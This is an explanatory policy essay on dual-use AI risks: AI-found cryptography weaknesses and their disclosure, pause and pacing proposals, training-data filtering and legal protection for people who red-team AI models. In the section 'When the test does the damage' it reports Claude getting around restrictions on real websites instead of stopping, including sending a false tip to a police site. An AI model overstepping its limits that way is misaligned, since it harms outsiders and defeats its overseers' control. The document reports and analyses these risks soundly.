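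Restricting a model's dangerous uses may protect people about as well as withholding the whole model. The public could use GPT-5.5 from April, and no comparable rise in attacks followed over the summer. But GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits, and in May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview. By contrast, Kimi K3's safeguards do not block exploit development. Moonshot AI planned to release its weights at the end of July, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. This timing is consistent with Kimi K3 contributing to the rise, but Martin does not name the open models that the attackers used.

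## Should laboratories search for dangerous capabilities before others do?

An AI company can restrict a dangerous capability only if it knows that a model has it, and the surest way to find out is to ask the model to do something dangerous. If the model finds a way to break a form of encryption, the company can warn defenders. But the company then also has an attack that may not have existed before, which a spy could steal or an employee could leak. Virologists argue over gain-of-function experiments for much the same reason.

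A weakness in an encryption method takes far longer to fix than most software flaws, because browsers, banks, phones and power companies all use the same few methods and each has to replace the weak one. In late 2026 two AI companies found such weaknesses.

### What the companies and governments confirmed

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every program that uses the affected cryptography, even carefully written ones. Both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates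 of the discoveries.

The public first heard of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

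Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which could in principle break the public-key methods in use today. It relies on different mathematics, and the two companies say it does not share the weaknesses they found. Switching therefore protects people even if an attacker can exploit those weaknesses without a quantum computer. Nobody has officially said whether that is possible. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the NSA's advice. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, as saying that such a warning from the agency was "quite rare".

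Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed the discovery. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He too saw no immediate threat.

The search has already changed the timetable for replacing the old methods. An order that President Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch their own systems, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical ones. Speeding up the work is expensive, so the new schedule is better evidence than the wording of their statement that the companies take the weaknesses seriously.

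Even a quick switch to new encryption can't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, and the NSA warned that they are collecting encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. A forged digital signature, however, is useful only while people still trust the old keys, so owners who replace those keys in time lose nothing.

### What comes from unnamed sources

On December 3 the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted a small team that worked closely with it to do any further research, according to a summary of the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also relays a Financial Times report in which two people said the findings did not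 compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects many websites and banks.

Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a similar account in Axios. The government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer, with Google involved to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and build on it. VandeHei does not name the sources for these claims. The two reports agree on the main point, but they may share some sources.

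OpenAI seems to have set its own limit. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Faisal dates the instruction to mid-November. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", a phrase Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* put in its headline. None of these reports establishes whether Chen was responding to the NSA.

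*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency publicly disputed the accounts of a pause request on December 8. Its statement that it isn't slowing AI leaves open whether it made the request, because a pause in one narrow kind of mathematics would hardly slow AI as a whole. In their joint statement three days earlier, the companies did not mention a request or announce a pause, but they said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies have therefore publicly accepted some limits on this research, whether or not the NSA asked for a pause.

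VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, outsiders can't judge whether this has prevented harm or merely delayed useful models. The NSA's earlier attempts to control cryptography at least became public, and inventors who objected to secrecy orders could go to the press.

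### What people did with half a warning

The government told everyone to hurry without saying what was wrong. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a post by a privacy and security researcher, describes how people tried to work it out for themselves. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed and could not share the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography.

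Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA told people to remove that the secret might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that works without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, though he added that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. Nobody has confirmed either account. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA does not call the listed algorithms weak in its guidance, and that the government does not approve any of them for its national security systems anyway.

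Whether or not Valsorda guessed correctly, his method shows why this kind of secret is hard to keep. The NSA could not tell defenders what to replace without publishing a list, and foreign intelligence agencies can read the same list. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. A skilled team with a good AI model now knows that some widely used method has a mathematical weakness, and may have a fair idea where to look. Flyorov had much less to go on in 1942, when he noticed that nuclear papers had disappeared from the journals.

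The warning helped defenders less than it could have. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that those who speak out risk losing access to their field's most important news. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published a short notice that named no algorithms. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems out of service. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and described the switch as a strategic priority, not an emergency. A hospital deciding whether to replace its equipment this year or in 2029 would find it hard to know which man's view to follow.

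Investors were guessing too, and that week cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in security companies rose. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the December 5 statements in *The world is not ending* as an attempt to avoid more mixed messages. An unnamed US official told them, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to read other people's messages. Only people with access to classified information could know, and Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts slightly against it. If the NSA did know, the case for letting companies search is stronger, because someone who finds a weakness and reports it can end a secret that a government would have kept for decades. Soghoian says the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably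 does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

### Why Anthropic published the lattice papers

On November 30, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published another attack that its AI had found, this one on lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the new post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular arrangement of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The encryption relies on certain problems about those points being hard to solve. Structured lattices have extra patterns that make the encryption more efficient, but an attacker may also be able to exploit them.

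Anthropic sent the papers to outside cryptographers on November 16 and showed them to the US government before publishing. The Cryptography Incident Review Group released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day the papers came out. The group found that, against the current standards, the new attack would need a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which were already far beyond anyone's reach.

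An attack that is useless today can still matter if the number of steps it needs grows more slowly than that of existing attacks as the problem gets bigger. As an invented example, suppose the best old attack on a problem of size n needs 2^(n/8) steps and a new one needs 2^((log₂ n)³). The new attack needs more steps than the old one at n = 4,096 but fewer at n = 32,768.

| Size of problem | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
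| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 2^128 | 2^1,000 |
| 65,536 | 2^8,192 | 2^4,096 |

The new attack is far worse at the smaller size and better at the larger one, although nobody could carry it out at either size. The result matters to designers, who had expected security to increase much faster with the size of the problem than it does. Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The review group expects other researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

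The two findings called for different treatment.

| | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they affect | Structured lattices, used in new standards | Some cryptography already in wide use |
| Official view of the danger | No practical consequences today | No immediate threat |
| Replacement | Other post-quantum designs, some not yet standardised | The existing post-quantum standards |
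| Who can check the work | Anyone | People whom the companies or governments brief |

Anthropic has not set out its reasons in detail, but Swire's comparison of what each side gains explains the choice well. Attackers cannot use the lattice papers until somebody builds a powerful quantum computer, while designers can start changing their plans now but need to see the mathematics to do so. The review group recommended that users choose the strongest settings of the current standards and combine methods that use different mathematics. It also asked for more variety in future standards. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also wants alternatives to lattices and favours hash-based methods, which turn data into a short digital fingerprint. He runs a company whose technology grew out of such methods.

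Publishing the withheld weaknesses, by contrast, would help attackers more than defenders. An attacker who learned the method might be able to use it while most of the internet still depends on the old cryptography, whereas most defenders only need to know which products to replace and how soon. That is a good reason to withhold the mathematics, but a weaker one to withhold the names of the affected algorithms, because much of the public already assumes the worst about all of them.

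### Should the search itself slow down?

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts secrecy of this kind but opposes slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She considers responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a weakness and protect themselves. But she argues that confidence in encryption comes from decades of experts trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. In her view, a pause would leave the weaknesses in place for an adversary to find.

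Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data. Such products usually depend on lattices, so her company benefits if customers stay calm about the lattice papers. Her reassurance therefore warrants some caution, but this interest matters less to her argument about research. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her in their joint statement, have a more direct interest in that argument because a pause would bind them.

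Those who favour a pause can answer that both discoveries came from companies with unreleased models that attackers do not have. Mathematicians had studied the methods for decades without publishing anything similar. If neither company had looked, the weaknesses might have stayed unknown until somebody else had an equally capable model. Two companies and at least one government now hold some or all of the details, which could be stolen however carefully they are disclosed. A rival also has more reason to look for a weakness once it knows that one exists.

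The two companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, any company with a model that good could probably have found them, and others will before long. If they found different ones, there may be many more to find, and each new search would add to the secrets that somebody has to guard.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose, as in Commey's model, that attackers obtain the method at a constant rate of r a year, and that everyone finishes replacing the old encryption after T years. Adding up the chance that attackers already have the method, from now until T, gives the average time for which people are exposed:

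T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r years.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any search attackers would find the method themselves at a rate of 0.2 a year and the switch would take four years. Searching raises the rate at which attackers get the method to 0.4 a year, because they can also steal it, but the warning speeds up the switch.

| Did companies search? | Attackers' rate, per year | Switch finished after | Average exposure |
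| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0.2 | 4 years | 1.25 years |
| Yes | 0.4 | 2 years | 0.62 years |
| Yes | 0.4 | 3 years | 1.25 years |
| Yes | 0.4 | 3.5 years | 1.62 years |

In this example, the search helps only if the warning brings the switch forward by at least a year. If attackers would have found the method at a rate of 1 a year anyway, the added risk of theft matters much less. Searching then raises their rate to 1.2, and finishing the switch six months early cuts the average exposure from 3.02 years to 2.68. So Goldwasser is right if adversaries are close behind, and a pause looks better if they are far behind and the companies' security is poor. The calculation leaves out messages that attackers have already recorded, which would make theft more harmful.

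AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Nobody has published a similar figure for attacks on encryption, and a hostile government may have better models than the public ones. But if the gap is similarly short, a pause in the United States would gain only months, while replacing the internet's encryption takes years. That favours searching, provided that the companies can guard what they find. The case for searching is also stronger because NIST had already published replacement standards, so people could act on the warning. That justification would not apply to a search for new ways to make a pathogen spread when no vaccine is in prospect.

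The new safeguards on the companies' models may hinder outside researchers. If a public model refuses to help with attacks on encryption, university cryptographers lose a tool for the kind of testing that Goldwasser describes, and a few companies do more of the searching. The companies could reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers access, as OpenAI did for security professionals with GPT-5.5.

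### Measuring a risk without making the weapon

Some tests for dangerous capabilities don't produce a new attack. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help untrained people do laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants tried tasks in a real laboratory that stood in for steps in producing a virus, so nobody had to make a dangerous one.

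About 5 percent of the people with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. So few people completed the core set that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

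The result is still useful because it tempers the computer-based study described earlier, in which AI brought novices up to expert level or beyond. Answering questions about an experiment is easier than keeping cells alive. A company might restrict a model too tightly if it looked only at the computer-based results, or too loosely if it looked only at this trial. The models also dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more. Because such trials take months to run and more months to write up, companies will always have replaced the tested models by the time the results are published.

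Cryptographers would find it harder to copy this approach. Hong and colleagues could measure a skill with harmless materials because completing the harmless version demonstrates most of what the test is meant to measure. But the only full proof that a model can break an unbroken encryption method is a way to break it. A company could instead test the model on ciphers that people have already broken, but the model may just reproduce published answers. The company could also invent a cipher with a hidden weakness and see whether the model finds it, much as Riegler and colleagues planted flaws in a program. Success would show that the model is good at this kind of work without putting anyone at risk, but it would not show whether the encryption people use is safe.

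### When the test does the damage

A test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and everyday work inside the company. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

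In one case in July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But Anthropic took two months to notice and report it, which the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but it was assessing its own mistakes, and the delay suggests it was not watching its tests closely enough to be sure of catching a serious one.

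Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes some tests less realistic, since a model may behave differently on an imitation website or fail a task it could have completed with a real search engine. AISI accepts this limitation when it tests hacking on simulated networks, where a model that goes beyond its instructions can damage only machines AISI built for the test. For a model that may be able to break into real systems, the added safety justifies the loss of realism. The choice is harder for tests of ordinary office work, which seem harmless but need the open internet most.

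## What does the record imply for rules on advanced AI?

When Anthropic cut its tests off from the internet, it made a rule only for itself. Several proposals from 2026 would bind every company that builds advanced AI, by banning some systems, slowing research or limiting releases. No government has tried such rules on this scale, but the earlier fields show which conditions let a restriction work. The table compares those fields with training a leading AI model and with using one after its developer has published the weights.

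| | Who can do it | Rare equipment | Copying | Repair | Do defenders need it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | Very many people | None | Free | Weeks to months | Often |
| Attacks on encryption | Few experts, now helped by AI | Little, before AI | Free | Years | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | A few states | Uranium or plutonium plants | Slow, even with stolen plans | None | No |
| Dangerous pathogens | Many trained biologists | Samples, for some | Takes laboratory skill | Slow or impossible | Yes, for vaccines and drugs |
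| Training a leading AI model | A few companies | Huge computing centres | Costly without the weights | Depends on the harm | Yes |
| Using a released AI model | Anyone with enough computing power | Some | Free | Nobody can recall it | Yes |

Training a leading AI model resembles building a nuclear weapon in that few organisations can do it and they need expensive equipment that is hard to hide. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies rules that act on computing power partly because inspectors can detect and monitor it. They would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, though, because an enrichment plant has few uses, while the same chips can train a model, test its safety or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need to know how the chips are used as well as how many there are.

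Theft can also undo years of secrecy, as it did with nuclear weapons, and it would do more damage with AI. Soviet engineers with stolen plans still had to build reactors, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Once a developer publishes the weights, the model spreads as freely as a computer virus. A national law can then do little about it, just as an American law could have done little about virus writers in Sofia.

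Other lessons apply less well to AI. Patching can limit the harm when a model finds flaws in software, but not when someone uses a model to forge a voice or design a pathogen. The precautions agreed at Asilomar worked well because biologists could test the danger in small, safe steps. AI researchers test their models too, but they can't always predict what a new one will be able to do.

A rule that stops AI development also stops some defensive work, because defenders need capable models to find software flaws before attackers do. Nuclear controls don't have this drawback, since people can build bunkers without nuclear weapons.

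### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to treat the most advanced AI much like nuclear weapons. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

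Some employees of the companies that the bill would restrict support it. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

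An American ban could work inside the United States, because only a few companies train the leading models. But the definition of a banned system is a problem. A company often learns what a model can do only after training it, so it could build a banned system without intending to. Leading models already match people at many kinds of mental work, so an official could also read the phrase "a broad range" as covering products on sale today. The American gain-of-function policy has a similar weakness.

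The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a ban without inspections can fail even when governments sign it. Inspectors would find an AI computing centre more easily than a secret biological laboratory, but they would still need access to learn what its owners were doing there.

### Waiting before AI improves AI

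Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it is hard to say where recursive self-improvement begins. AI companies have for years used AI to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other extreme, a model might one day design its successor without any person understanding the work.

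Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly stronger model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Companies would also have to assess each new model's risks, submit the model to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block any release or training run it considered too dangerous.

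Amodei opposes a general pause. He considers it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the technology has great benefits. Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the wait on its own models. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much such measures would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate assumes that other research and development continues, so the company can keep improving its methods while it waits to train. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The table compares this estimate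 with the group's estimates for other measures.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
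| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

The estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and reached a similar result for superintelligence. They explain that during each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The total delay can still exceed 60 days because each new model brings another wait.

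All these figures depend on how quickly AI learns to do research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changed one assumption, how fast AI improves at judging which results will hold up in real use, and its projected date for AI able to outperform top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month difference is longer than any delay in the table. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days given for each.

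The two-to-three-day estimate also leaves out the pause's main purposes, which were to protect Anthropic's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because a company can fall behind its competitors without slowing the field much. If the extra security prevents a theft, the pause will have been worth far more than a three-day slowdown of the field.

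*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the 15 percent cap. Companies would publish how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to research on making models more capable and 4 percent to other research, including safety. A cap would move much of that 64 percent to customers and safety work, so defenders could keep using existing models, much as paying customers kept access to Cobalt Strike.

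A cap on R&D compute requires auditors to tell capabilities research from other work, and a waiting period requires them to know which model the researchers are using. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), the AI Futures Project finds the two about equally good and would ideally combine them. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a California bill, introduced on December 8, that would combine them for the largest developers from April 2027. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

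OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would not go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but warn that a developer could deliberately make a very capable model score badly. An auditor can check a share of computing power more directly.

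### Would a pause store up a faster jump?

Opponents of a pause often warn of an overhang. During a pause, chips keep improving and companies keep buying them. Researchers may also collect ideas they are not allowed to try at full scale. When the pause ends, companies can use all of this at once, and AI may advance so quickly that society and safety researchers have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

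Gan's equations show how much growth in computing power could shorten the delay from a pause. In one scenario, computing power quadruples every year, and without a pause AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost all mental work. If quadrupling research computing power doubles the speed of research, then capabilities research that stops for a year and resumes with its usual share of the larger supply would make the same progress in about 11 months. The year-long pause would therefore delay the result by only about five months.

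*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes between an overhang making a pause less helpful and making it harmful. The example supports the first, weaker claim, because AI still reaches the same level five months later than it would have without the pause. The pause would be harmful overall only if squeezing 18 months of progress into 11 did more damage than the extra time prevented. That could happen if safety researchers learn little until they can study the newer models.

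A government could also prevent the jump. Gan points out that a company starting a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to repeat the original 18 months of progress at the original speed. A cap at that level after the pause would preserve the full year's delay and leave more computing power for safety research. An overhang is therefore a stronger argument against lifting a pause all at once than against pausing.

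History offers little support for expecting a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress that found no good example of one. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved from 1939 until 1963 and then rose rapidly once drivers could get jet engines developed for aircraft. In stem-cell research, American output recovered after the funding limits without jumping ahead of the trend.

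AI Impacts suggests that temporary bans often become permanent, that investors and talented people leave a restricted field, and that chip makers would slow down if AI companies stopped buying. The point about chip makers is weaker for a pause that covers only research, because companies would still need chips to serve customers. The regulatory record supports the claim that temporary bans often become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points to moratoria on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes that governments may never lift. Even the gain-of-function pause, which ended in 2017, was followed by a broader ban in 2026.

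Some opponents of a pause fear that progress would never resume. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI now depends so heavily on growing investment that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, and considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. Opponents can't consistently predict both that a pause would drive investors away for years and that it would lead to a very rapid catch-up.

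### Would a rival overtake?

A slowdown in one country also gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months, and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US lead over China in months matters less than its advantage in computing power for AI, of which it has about nine times as much. That advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would slow China too, because its companies would have less advanced models to copy or steal. China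 would be slowed in this way only while it trailed, since a leader has less to gain from copying.

A year's delay would be valuable only if researchers used it well. In Gan's scenario, a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the original pace can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. But the 75 percent comes from an AI Futures Project example, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If safety research proves much less productive than Gan assumes, the risk would remain high even with a year's delay.

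Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead, and so wants a pause followed by negotiations with China. An agreement to pause would become harder to keep over time. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but only about six after two years of full compliance, because computing power keeps growing. Inspectors would then have to detect cheating about twice as fast. Limits on buying chips would help, just as scarce uranium helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

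### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). A leading company can handle more paperwork than a new competitor, and it has the most to lose from being overtaken. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the wish to slow down may be sincere but thinks a slower pace would also suit the leading companies' strategy.

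Some parts of the plan go against Anthropic's interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the federal rules. A company trying mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite of both. A wait before using new models for research would also set back the leading company most, because its newest model is the most useful.

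Capture can also happen after a law passes, if the people who judge a model's safety come to depend on its developer. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this where companies have to argue that a model is safe and outside auditors judge those arguments. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the verdict would rest on judgement, and auditors would be under pressure to approve. The dispute over the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed the same weakness. Rules based on dates or shares of computing power leave less room for such disputes, though they don't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

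### Open weights and filtered training data

A limit on open weights has to take effect before a model's release. Commey's result about low-skill attackers supports such a limit. Saxe's worry about reliance on Chinese models is a reason against it. In 2024, NTIA advised the American government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them, because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

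The evidence of danger is stronger now, but attackers can also replace a restricted model more easily. An American limit would not bind the Chinese companies that make GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Such a limit would keep a capability from attackers only if American developers were about to release something better than what China already offers. It could still be worthwhile for a model well ahead of the others, especially if selected defenders received the model first.

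Developers may be able to make an open model safer by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data that had been automatically filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data showed much less knowledge of the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

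O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on as many as 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected only after training. This resistance matters for open-weight models because an attacker who has the weights can usually train away protections added after training.

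Later work suggests that more precise filters do less damage to useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, which had under two billion parameters, did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. The method worked better as the models grew. Anthropic researchers reported a more modest result in 2025. Their filtering removed about a third of a model's advantage over guessing on questions about dangerous weapons.

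Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing facts in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use them. An attacker with the right published papers could therefore get around much of the protection, which is another reason for journals to be careful with methods sections.

Filtering training data also works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good general assistant. But a model that can repair code has most of the skills needed to find flaws in it, and a filter that removed those skills would also take them away from defenders.

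### Protecting people who test AI models

Outside researchers find problems that a company overlooks or would rather not publicise, but the survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues showed that the law can easily discourage them. People who test AI models face similar legal risks. To find out whether a model will help with an attack, they have to ask it for that help, which a company's terms of service may forbid. Research on harmful AI behaviour also lacks the copyright exemption that security research has.

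In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also promise not to close those people's accounts. Software researchers need the second promise less, because they can often buy a product and test their own copy. Someone studying a model that runs on its developer's servers can't continue once the company cuts off access.

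Amodei's embedded evaluators would see things that no outsider can, such as unreleased models and internal security. But there would be few of them, and a company that chooses its own evaluators can choose agreeable ones, whereas independent researchers decide for themselves what to investigate.

A criminal could claim to be doing research, so legal protection for researchers needs conditions. Lawmakers could apply the conditions in Belgium's and Portugal's laws on software research to AI with little change. Reporting would need to work differently, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other models. A researcher who finds such a trick may have to warn several companies at once, as Kaminsky did with the makers of DNS software.
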